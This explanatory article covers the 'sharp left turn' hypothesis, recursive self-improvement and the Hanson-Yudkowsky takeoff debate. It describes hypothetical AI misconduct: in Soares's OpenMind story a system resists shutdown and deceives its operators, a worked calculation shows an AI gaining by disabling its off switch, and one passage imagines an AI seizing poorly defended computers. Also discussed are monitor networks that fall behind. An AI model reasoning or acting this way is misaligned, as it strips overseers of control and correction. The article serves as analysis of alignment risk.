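# The sharp left turn: sudden generality in place of recursive self-improvement as the cause of an AI takeover

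## Two explanations of how an AI could become dangerous suddenly

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system quickly becomes competent in many fields that its training did not cover, and the methods that had kept its behaviour in line with its developers' wishes stop working. Nate Soares introduced the term in June 2022 in the essay *A central AI alignment problem*. In an older explanation of sudden danger from AI, a system improves its own design, and each new version is better at this than the last. Soares wrote that he was describing something different, and pointed out that humans surpass other animals even though they lack the understanding and control needed to redesign their own minds.

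Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does research and public outreach aimed at preventing human extinction from artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the long-term future of AI, co-founded MIRI in 2000 and is its senior research fellow, according to its *Our Team* page. Both men argue as advocates. MIRI now holds that extinction is the default outcome of current AI development and that the work should stop until someone solves the alignment problem. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes this case for general readers.

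The dispute concerns successors to general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT already fit that definition. Soares meant a stronger kind of generality, in which a system is highly competent in fields far from anything its training covered.

### How developers train a neural network

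A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules of arithmetic that use them to turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Developers then feed the network a lot of text and, at each point, compare its prediction with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. If that probability is 0.20, the loss is 1.61, and if it is 0.21, the loss is 1.56.

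Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight, a calculation called backpropagation works out how much the loss would change if that one weight moved slightly. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of each step. For a large model, the program repeats the step over trillions of tokens of text.

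In the next stage of training, people or other programs grade the network's answers, and a similar adjustment of the weights makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Developers do much of their work on safe behaviour at this stage, for instance by rewarding the model when it declines to help build a bomb. The weights usually stay the same after release. A user's instructions change what the model does within a conversation, but not its weights.

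Engineers choose the text, the grades and the size of the network, but not the weights. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the code that runs the training is ordinary and readable, while the resulting network is a mass of numbers whose workings almost nobody inspects. They add that very little is known about those workings. This is a judgement about how far the research has got, since researchers have decoded parts of some networks, but few people in the field would claim they can tell from the weights what a large model will do.

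Writers on the subject call gradient descent an outer optimizer because it shapes the network from outside. Natural selection similarly shaped the human brain over many generations, and the brain then learned things within a single life. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman argues that training is more like evolution than learning, and that the word "learning" is misleading. People learn continuously, he says, while deep learning has separate phases for training and use. The comparison with evolution matters because evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence. It is loose, though, because natural selection had no foresight. Soares grants that human developers, who can anticipate trouble and change their training procedures, have a better chance than it did.

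Developers can score a network only on the situations they give it, and beyond those they rely on generalization, which means performing well, or behaving as intended, in situations unlike those in training. A model trained on mathematics problems mostly in English has generalized if it can solve them in Portuguese. Any difference between the training situations and later ones is a distribution shift, and some shifts are harder to handle than others. An image classifier trained only on pictures of cows in green pastures may fail to recognize a cow on a beach, because green backgrounds helped lower its loss as much as the animal's shape did. Developers hold back some examples for testing, but these usually come from the same collection as the training examples, so a good test result is weak evidence that the classifier will recognize cows on beaches.

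### Capabilities and alignment

Suppose a small firm hires a bookkeeper, and the owner goes through the ledgers with her every Friday. Over two years she becomes very good at the work, and the books are in order at every review. Her capabilities are what she can do with accounts, such as finding a hidden cost or reading a tax rule. Her alignment is the extent to which she uses those skills as the owner intends and accepts it when he overrules her. Skill with accounts would also help her embezzle, so the owner learns little about her alignment by testing her capabilities.

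Now the owner moves abroad and the Friday meetings end. The bookkeeper's knowledge of tax law is as useful as before because the law hasn't changed. But her two years of tidy ledgers may have come from honesty or from the prospect of the Friday meetings. This is a distribution shift in which capabilities carry over but alignment may not.

Likewise, an AI system's capabilities are what it can do, whatever it is aimed at, and its alignment is the extent to which it pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. The two are easy to confuse because developers measure both by scoring answers. A language model that answers moral questions correctly can identify what people regard as right, which is a capability. For this reason, Soares does not count such answers, which people often find reassuring, as much evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

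### Self-improvement and the generality threshold

In the self-improvement explanation, AI becomes dangerous through a chain of machines, each of which builds a better designer than itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes. He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines". Yudkowsky's early writings called the first system in such a chain a seed AI. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take less than two years, however many redesigns it included. If each improvement were instead harder to find than the last, progress could slow and eventually stop.

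In the threshold explanation, developers train a model by the ordinary method, perhaps a larger one than before, and at some point it becomes broadly competent, as humans are and chimpanzees are not. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the two species' brains have the same main parts, and that the human brain is three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring. The human brain has no special module for engineering. Ancestral brains grew gradually, yet only the human lineage has reached the Moon. On this view, an AI could pass a similar threshold without anyone intending it and without ever modifying its own code.

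The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is behind much of the advocacy for both explanations. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that from 2000 to 2006 the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had the stated mission to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Soares and Yudkowsky still consider recursive self-improvement a possible cause. Their companion page *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* gives "a decent chance" that development gets out of control once AIs can automate all of AI research, then immediately discusses primate brains. They also list feedback loops among the common causes of threshold effects, so they treat self-improvement as one of several ways to cross a threshold.

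Differing definitions of recursive self-improvement add to the overlap between the two explanations. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work of improving AI. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. It is debatable whether it is happening in the narrower sense of an AI improving its own design and getting better at doing so each time.

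Both explanations are about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Whether a takeoff is fast or slow is a separate question from whether it is smooth or abrupt. Bacteria that double every hour grow along a smooth curve, yet a colony that takes a day or two to become visible covers the dish within hours after that. A smooth cause can also have an abrupt effect, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with nuclear fission. The outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron in the material goes on to produce. Starting from a million neutrons, an average of 0.99 leaves about 43 after a thousand generations, while an average of 1.01 leaves about 21 billion. Adding a little uranium can raise the average from below 1 to above it. A steady trend in what goes into an AI system therefore does not settle whether its effects on the world will be steady.

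### Three separate claims

Soares describes a single event with several parts. Some team's AI begins to generalize so far beyond its training that it masters subjects such as physics and bioengineering. "In the same stroke" its alignment proves shallow, and the system can threaten the world "more-or-less singlehandedly". Debates about the sharp left turn often treat these parts as a single claim, though one could accept any part and reject the rest.

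Whether a generality threshold exists is a question only about capabilities. If one does exist, and the developers' alignment methods keep working as a system crosses it, the developers would own an extremely capable system that still accepted correction. That would be very disruptive and might give the owners dangerous power, but it would not be an AI takeover.

Alignment might also fail without any threshold, as Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly. Their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and how fast this happens makes little difference to it. In their view, a threshold reduces the time available. Waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything would be a reasonable plan if progress from there were slow, but would otherwise be fatal.

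Whether an AI can overpower everyone else depends on its rivals as well as its own abilities. If several companies are a few months apart, the first AI to cross the threshold may soon have rivals. Soares reports a similar objection, that some larger body, such as a state, would already have a somewhat weaker AI that could stop any single system from taking control of the future. He replies that the one precedent went differently, since humans with their machines far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo carried. But those animals had no comparable intelligence, whereas the competing AI developers would be nearly equal in strength.

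### The points in dispute

Five disagreements account for most of the debate. Three are about whether there is a threshold, one is about alignment, and one is about power.

1. What human evolution shows. Soares treats the human lead over chimpanzees as a precedent for general ability arriving quickly. Those who answer him doubt that the break was so sharp, or credit it to the invention of culture, which AI systems already have from the text they train on.

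2. Whether abilities jump as models grow. Developers plot the performance of AI systems against their size and the computing power spent on them, and the two sides read these scaling curves differently. A smooth curve is some evidence against a threshold, though the fission case shows why it may not be conclusive.

3. Whether today's language models are already past the threshold. If they are, the crossing happened without catastrophe. If they are not, something must be missing, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates.

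4. Whether alignment carries over when capabilities grow. Soares argues from evolution that it will not: natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, and it produced people who use condoms. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. He traces part of the conflict to different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it.

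5. Whether crossing a threshold would by itself give one AI decisive power. A system could be broadly competent and badly aligned and still face other AIs, limited computing power and governments able to switch it off. The answer turns on how large the jump is and how closely the next developer follows.

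## The earlier explanation: an AI that rewrites itself

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. He called the first of these machines the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good was too sure, because his argument gives a reason to expect a second, better machine but leaves open how much better each machine will be than the last. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in the series would then be less than 22 percent better than the first, even though the improvements never end.

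Around 2000 Yudkowsky turned Good's inference into a plan for building a "seed AI". Good's machine starts out above the human level, whereas a seed AI could start well below it, provided it was skilled at improving its own program. Developers went on to build neural networks, which would have more difficulty improving themselves because nobody designed them for it, according to the entry on *recursive self improvement* at LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded.

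### What changes when an optimizer works on itself

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account in late 2008, in a blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI later published the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a fast, local jump in capability, in which one AI gets far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours.

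He starts with optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random will almost certainly produce something that can't travel, so a process that reliably produces working cars has a lot of optimization power. Engineers have it, and so does natural selection, which produces working animals.

Yudkowsky argued that, until now, the optimizer has hardly changed while its products improved. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. People invented writing, calculus and the steam engine with roughly the same brains as the first farmers. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which made evolution work better, and science, which improved how people think. He thought these events marked the great accelerations in history.

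An AI that can program removes this separation. Suppose its programmers ask it to write a chess program. Its own workings stay the same. Then they ask it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is another programming problem, but the AI can replace its own memory algorithm with the new one. It then starts every later problem, including the next improvement to itself, with a better memory.

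Earlier programs had rewritten themselves, but their improvements soon stopped. An optimizing compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code, can process its own source code. It then runs faster, perhaps by 50 percent, but it still makes the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to find new rules. It made a few useful changes and then stopped finding more. Yudkowsky thought these programs stopped improving because they had far less optimization power than the people who wrote them, and soon used up the few improvements within their reach. He therefore expected human programmers to do most of the early work on a seed AI. The explosion would begin only when the AI's own improvements were large enough to lead to more of them.

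### Returns to cognitive reinvestment

The outcome depends on how much additional ability an AI gains by using its current ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky called this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that the debate volume reprints. In 2008 he had compared the process to owning a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who saves the payments without reinvesting them has $600 after fifty years, while one who uses each payment to buy more of the same bonds has about $11,700.

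A simple equation captures the difference. Let I be the AI's ability, starting at 1, and let t be time in years:

dI/dt = I^a

The left side is the speed at which ability grows. The exponent a sets how strongly that speed depends on current ability. The percentage growth rate is I^(a − 1), which falls as I rises if a is below 1, stays constant if a equals 1, and rises if a is above 1. The solution is I = e^t when a equals 1, and otherwise I = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1 − a)).

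| Exponent a | Ability after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | no value: infinite at year 2 |

All three start out growing 100 percent a year. By year ten, the growth rate in the first row has fallen to about 17 percent. In the last row, ability becomes infinite after two years, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

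Toby Ord, who analysed equations of this kind for Forethought, says that people who use them expect the model to stop matching reality before the singularity, perhaps after ability has grown by many orders of magnitude. He also shows that the singularity disappears if each trip around the feedback loop takes some fixed minimum time, however large the gains per trip. If each AI had to spend a month training its successor, for example, ability could still grow extremely fast, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

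The exponent doesn't determine how many years the process takes, so a system headed for a singularity could look unremarkable for a long time. If the right side of the equation is 0.05 × I^1.5, for example, ability starts out growing at 5 percent a year, quadruples in twenty years and reaches the singularity in year forty.

Yudkowsky claimed that recursion should either "flatline or blow up". This doesn't follow from the equation, since an exponent of 0.5 produces growth that does neither. He knew that such equations could not describe a self-improving AI, and he based the claim on history. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, brains had improved steadily or slightly faster than that. Human brains had then stayed constant while technology grew exponentially or faster. He reasoned that if the output of such a process became its own optimizer, only a precisely tuned law of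 diminishing returns would keep its progress on a timescale that people could follow. He called this narrow possibility the soft-takeoff keyhole.

A reader of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the next post in the series, objected that if he couldn't make quantitative predictions, he couldn't rule out a takeoff of six months or more. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. But an astronomer can calculate the size of that region, while in 2008 nobody had measured either the exponent or the speed of the process for AI. Yudkowsky's conclusion that only a narrow range of values would produce a slow takeoff therefore depended on his guess about which values were plausible.

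Economists have since made the guess easier to discuss by breaking the exponent into parts. In the version Ord sets out, AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the exponent is 1 + λ − β. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is explosive. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate falls over time.

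### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted that a small project could outgrow the rest of the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing technologies that others build on. In the debate he asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and plans to emerge suddenly and take over the world. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

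The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up the work of improving computers. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and networked editing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved them, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. In a later post he compared minds to cities. New York is immensely valuable, but nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one planner build a place worth many times more, since most of what makes a city work is getting many details right.

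Hanson was also unpersuaded by the growth equations. He argued that in a real economy dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can get equations that predict explosive growth by picking two factors and leaving out the rest, including diminishing returns. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-dominating within a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought this figure was misleading. He expected some years of human work to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before it had advanced nanotechnology, with the rest of the growth coming afterwards. He also said that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week.

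Yudkowsky's answer about Engelbart was that better tools had not changed their users' brains, so only a small part of each gain fed into the next. He also argued that the gains would stay with one AI, because each project in 2008 had its own architecture and a program could not use what another had learned unless someone put immense effort into translating it. An improvement to one AI's code would therefore help that AI and hardly anyone else. Humans would be like a country that no one can invest in, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain.

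That second argument has held up poorly. Most leading language models now use the same basic design, the transformer, and a useful training method can spread from one company to another in months. The evidence better supports him on a related question. He doubted that an AI built only for, say, biology research could reach humanlike performance, because such work requires abilities that would also let the AI learn many other jobs. The systems that have come closest are general-purpose models that also write code and poetry.

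### The chimpanzee in the same posts

This debate already included the comparison between humans and chimpanzees that the threshold explanation later relied on, and Yudkowsky used it in two ways.

*Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008, used human evolution as evidence about the returns to improving brain design. A modest enlargement of the brain, about sixfold even in the prefrontal cortex, had brought an enormous gain in what its owners could build. The last steps also did not take evolution much longer than earlier ones. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to develop from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to develop from *Homo habilis*. Yudkowsky inferred that the search for better brain designs had not met diminishing returns up to the human level. Since blind evolution had met no such barrier, he thought an intelligent designer should not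 expect one at that level either.

Hanson said he did not yet understand this argument. He granted that evolution is stupid and has probably left large improvements undiscovered, but he saw no reason to think anyone would find many of them quickly. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could simply correct visible flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend clinging to silly ideas. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson's argument was stronger on this point, since noticing a flaw gives little indication of how hard it is to fix.

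A day after the first post, *Hard Takeoff* used the same comparison to suggest another possible cause of a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement was the biggest reason to expect one, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Humans had broken with the past without it. The gap between them and chimpanzees, which share about 95 percent of their DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. He also gave reasons for doubt. Several million years is long enough for many adaptations to add up, evolution can't literally have left a finished machine waiting for one gear, and the comparison may not apply to AIs that people build.

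The post also described how an AI could make a jump by suddenly getting more hardware. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but it could make them sooner if it took over poorly defended computers on the internet or rented a bigger cluster. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky noted that this step "isn't particularly recursive", although the extra computing power would speed up any self-improvement already under way.

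The 2013 report again used the evolution of the human brain to help estimate the returns on cognitive reinvestment, alongside Moore's Law and the history of chess programs. The threshold idea was therefore still secondary.

### How self-improvement lost its central place

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky described a scenario that he said would count against him "to some degree". In it, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that is good at many tasks but can't really modify itself, then use huge amounts of hardware to improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps up to average human ability. He thought this less likely than a self-improving AI, but language models developed in roughly that way. He ruled out programmers pushing such a mind well past the level of a very smart human while its progress stays smooth.

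Yudkowsky made his first prominent adjustment in October 2017, just after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Training changed the program's weights but not its learning method. Yudkowsky wrote that most of his case against Hanson had been about self-improvement, and that Go now showed "you don't even need self-improvement" to get something that looks like foom. He counted this in his favour, because a simple architecture had overtaken centuries of accumulated human knowledge in days. It was also a concession, because the mechanism he had defended at greatest length was no longer needed. The result is weak evidence about general intelligence, because Go has fixed rules and a program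 can generate unlimited practice games, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged.

In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the matter with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and MIRI published the conversations. He said that during the 2010s deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. Yet he did not give up the older idea. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, summed up Yudkowsky's position as a "pit of generality", in which an AI that comes close enough to the edge is bound to improve in a catastrophic way. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that gets high enough would very probably boost itself to strong superintelligence, and added that "high enough" should not be very far above the human level.

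Christiano thought the concession missed the point. He described Yudkowsky as having updated towards an AI that can do "crazy stuff before it does much self-improvement", as if events had happened in an unexpected order. Christiano asked why anyone had expected AI to be so much better at AI research than at other work. In his view, software-writing AI had behaved much like AI in other fields and looked likely to reach the human level at about the same time. If he is right, self-improvement begins gradually, as AI gets better at it along with many other kinds of work, and nothing special happens when an AI first becomes able to do it.

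By June 2022 the order of the two arguments had reversed. That month Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for pessimism, which used the human case to illustrate a sharp gain in capability that breaks earlier safeguards. Soares's essay on the sharp left turn, which remarks that humans can't redesign their own minds, followed within days. The evidence about chimpanzees had hardly changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky called it light, but AI had advanced quickly while people, not programs, designed each new system.

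In these texts, self-improvement went from the main cause of the jump to one possible cause, though Yudkowsky still expected it once a system was capable enough. Clara Collier, reviewing his and Soares's 2025 book in *More Was Possible*, found the old story of a feedback loop in AI research roughly intact in its first two thirds. She complained that the book barely defends the sudden takeoff this story involves. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed, because without a radical break in progress developers could learn from weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrived. Only the original form of the seed AI, a program that people write by hand so that it can rewrite itself, was replaced. A trained network's abilities lie in its weights, and as far as anyone knows it can't read those well enough to redesign itself.

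## The sharp left turn argument as Soares and Yudkowsky make it

Soares posted his essay on 15 June 2022, according to LessWrong's index page *Sharp Left Turn*. Ten days earlier, Yudkowsky (2022) had published *AGI ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would kill everyone. Both writers argue that once an AI's abilities start to carry over to situations far from its training, its good behaviour will not. Yudkowsky makes this argument in a few items of his list, while Soares builds his whole essay around it.

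### The difficulty of aiming an AI at anything

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he thinks alignment is, technically, roughly as hard as other scientific fields that people have mastered. Intelligence may be more complicated than physics, but people can observe a working mind from the inside, which they can't do with particles. He is pessimistic partly because people will probably have to master alignment before they have spent much time working with AGI, since he expects an accident to kill everyone within a few years of AGI's arrival unless somebody first takes drastic action to prevent it. He also thought that almost nobody was working on the central difficulty, which is how to aim a very capable AI at any chosen goal at all. This seemed to him harder than choosing a good goal.

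Yudkowsky's test case for this is an AI that must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes great ability. If the AI makes the copy, its developers can direct it, and if it then stops, they can also limit it. One commenter under the essay doubted that this was a fair test, because an AI that cared about people would hardly stop then, while 1.8 people die every second.

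In a follow-up post, Soares considered the easier task of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, a goal that is simple to define and gives the AI no reason to stop. He thought nobody knew how to build even that, if the AI had to keep the goal while becoming far more capable. Developers could train it to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expected it to do something else after the turn.

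### OpenMind's good results

Soares invents a company called OpenMind to show what he expects a developer to see. It trains AI systems in many video games and simulated environments, and they learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in plain English. OpenMind trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they will accept being switched off. It also trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they will have little impact on their surroundings. When it gives them moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, they learn the right answers as easily as the answers to any other question, and the staff conclude that alignment turned out to be easy.

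Then one of the systems takes the sharp left turn, quickly becoming capable far outside its training. Some of OpenMind's training survives. For example, the company had trained its systems not to convince themselves that bad situations are unlikely, and the new system still avoids this error. But the training for shutdown fails, and the system begins to avoid being switched off and to deceive the operators when deception helps.

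These two lessons differ in how useful they are to the system itself. A system that underestimates dangers will do worse at almost any task, so it gains from keeping the correction. Letting an operator switch it off helps the operator but rarely helps the system do its task.

OpenMind's systems passed every test before the turn, and Soares expects real systems to do the same. He predicts that AIs will improve on measures of alignment and that this will create a false sense of security. The story illustrates his prediction but isn't evidence for it, because he chose how it ends. As the story shows, the most important thing to observe would be how a system trained to accept shutdown behaves once it can do much more than it could in training.

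### The attractor well and the free parameter

Soares thinks good reasoning is an attractor, which he calls a well. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor in the same sense, because a ball released anywhere on the side rolls down to it. Forecasting the weather, winning a strategy game and repairing a computer program all reward checking guesses against the evidence and planning several steps ahead, so training on any of them pushes a system towards the same methods. He compares these methods to the laws of arithmetic, which hold whether someone is adding apples or pebbles.

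If he is right, a system trained on enough different tasks will eventually acquire methods that also work in fields it wasn't trained on. Soares gives this as one reason to expect the turn if developers push their systems far enough. It would also explain how natural selection produced general intelligence without planning to. A system needn't come close to perfect reasoning to become formidable, since humans are far more capable than chimpanzees and still reason badly by any absolute standard.

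The well has what Soares calls a free parameter, a quantity that the rest of the system leaves open: the goal. The textbook formula for rational choice shows what he means. A planner picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

expected value of *a* = sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

P is the planner's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes the action, and U is how much it values that outcome. The world determines which estimates are accurate, so good planners tend to agree about P. Nothing in the formula favours one U over another. Similarly, a navigation app needs a correct map and a good method for finding routes, but these work equally well for any destination.

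A later reviewer of the essay on LessWrong, who had not worked on the problem, suggested how this could happen during training. Early on, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve its developers' goals. Gradient descent favours anything that scores better, and at some point a single general planner may score better than the collection. The planner would represent its goals differently, and it could have any goal that leads to good scores in training. Training would then replace the old system with a more capable one without copying over the old one's goals. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment showing this.

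Another commenter accepted that accurate thinking has a common structure, and that pursuing goals consistently perhaps does too, but asked why an AI should acquire both at about the same time. The commenter drew an analogy to matter and energy, which are at bottom the same thing. Someone who predicted before the industrial revolution that cheap energy would soon bring vast amounts of new matter would still have been wrong, because making a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. An AI might likewise become superhuman at science long before it pursued any goal consistently enough to resist its operators. Soares's image of a well doesn't rule this out. It explains why scientific ability should generalize, but a dangerous AI also needs a stable goal, and Soares gives much less argument that general ability brings one.

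### What reality corrects

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in the list *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website, is about feedback. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions", he writes. A wrong prediction increases the loss, so gradient descent corrects it. But gradient descent doesn't correct a goal that leads to the right behaviour in every training situation, even if it leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

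Two customer-service programs in training might have different goals, one to solve customers' problems and the other to get high ratings. If the customers in training always give high ratings when the program solves their problem, both programs write the same replies and have the same loss, so gradient descent doesn't favor either. But if a program believes that refunds take five days when they take three, it will repeatedly give wrong answers, and training will soon correct the belief.

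Developers can add cases in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as customers who give high ratings for flattery, and this works for the cases they think of. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why it would not be enough. Developers can't train an AI not to kill them by letting a dangerous system try and then penalizing it, so they must train in safe conditions and hope that the lesson carries over to dangerous ones. Human graders also make systematic mistakes, and a system that learns to predict their grades perfectly learns the mistakes too. An AI may not seriously consider overthrowing its operators until it expects to succeed. Developers could stage that choice earlier in a toy setting and train the AI against overthrowing them, but he expects this to produce only patches that a much more capable system would break.

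Beliefs and goals differ less during training than his sentence suggests, because training also leaves many beliefs untested. A model may hold false beliefs about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry that nothing in its training would reveal. After training, a system that learns while it works will discover these errors when its experiments fail, and it has a reason to fix them whatever its goal is. It has no similar reason to replace its goal with the one its developers meant, so its goal probably can't improve without their help.

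Yudkowsky adds that alignment has no simple core like that of intelligence for gradient descent to find. Several commenters under Soares's essay disputed this. One suggested that an AI that understood people in detail could correct itself towards what they really want, which would give alignment a well of its own. Another answered that such a well might exist but be tiny, like a teacup beside the Grand Canyon, so a system would have to land in it almost exactly.

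### Why the safeguards break

The argument so far leaves an AI's goal unsettled, which might do little harm by itself. Soares makes the stronger claim that growing ability will break safeguards that used to work, because most goals give a capable system a reason to get round them. This is usually called instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

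Suppose an AI values finishing its task at V, and there is a 30 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.70V. If disabling the switch raises its chance of finishing to 95 percent, its expected value rises to 0.95V, a gain of 0.25V whether the task is to make diamonds or to cure patients.

Now suppose training has made the AI reluctant to touch the switch, and this reluctance counts as a loss of 10. The most valuable task in training is worth 20, so disabling the switch would gain the AI at most 5 and lose it 10, and it always leaves the switch alone. After the turn, it can see plans worth 1,000. Disabling the switch now gains it 250 and still loses it only 10, so it disables the switch. The reluctance remains, but it was only strong enough to outweigh the gains available in training.

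Developers would try to build an AI whose reluctance grows with the stakes, or one that doesn't weigh shutdown against its task at all. Yudkowsky reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it, and failed to find one. He compares the task to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic from many problems to treat 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. Training might produce that answer on the problems it covers, but the exception would probably break on new ones.

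The institute's failure shows that the problem is difficult, but the institute is a small research group, so its failure is weak evidence that nobody can solve the problem. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it is unsolvable. He says a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The calculation also assumes an AI that weighs outcomes and acts on the total. The commenter's question about the well was whether AI systems become planners of that kind as they become more general.

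### What the developers could still do

Soares thinks developers must either keep a system aligned through the turn or align it afterwards. In the follow-up post, he goes through other researchers' proposals and explains why he thinks most would fail, but warns that he may have misrepresented them.

His main reason is that a system's new abilities might not come from gradient descent. People developed technology by passing on knowledge through their culture, while their genes barely changed. An AI could similarly gain abilities by learning and reasoning as it runs. Training would then no longer be the main source of the system's new abilities, and developers who planned to correct bad behaviour with further training would find this slow and difficult. He considers the objection that each training step teaches a system both how to pursue goals and which goals to pursue, so training with a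 perfect measure of success would eventually make it both capable and aligned. He replies that this assumes all the gains in ability come from training.

Soares sees a related weakness in proposals to monitor the system with a second network, trained to report what the first one knows, including any plan to deceive. He expects the first system to develop concepts that the second can't read, just as a brain scanner good enough to decode a monkey's vision would tell its users little about a mathematician's thoughts on topology. A monitor able to keep up would probably have to take the turn itself, and the developers would then have to keep the monitor honest too. He expects a similar problem if developers divide the work among many narrow AIs. Either the narrow systems are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again.

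Soares was more positive about the work of John Wentworth, a researcher who suspects that useful concepts have a common mathematical form that any mind would discover. If so, people might be able to find the concept of diamond inside an alien mind and make diamond the mind's goal. Soares doubted that the idea was right but thought it addressed the real problem.

Most of these criticisms rest on the assumption that much of an AI's ability will come from somewhere other than the training its developers control. Today's language models got most of their ability in training, and their weights usually stay fixed afterwards. The criticisms therefore apply to a kind of system that Soares expects to arrive later.

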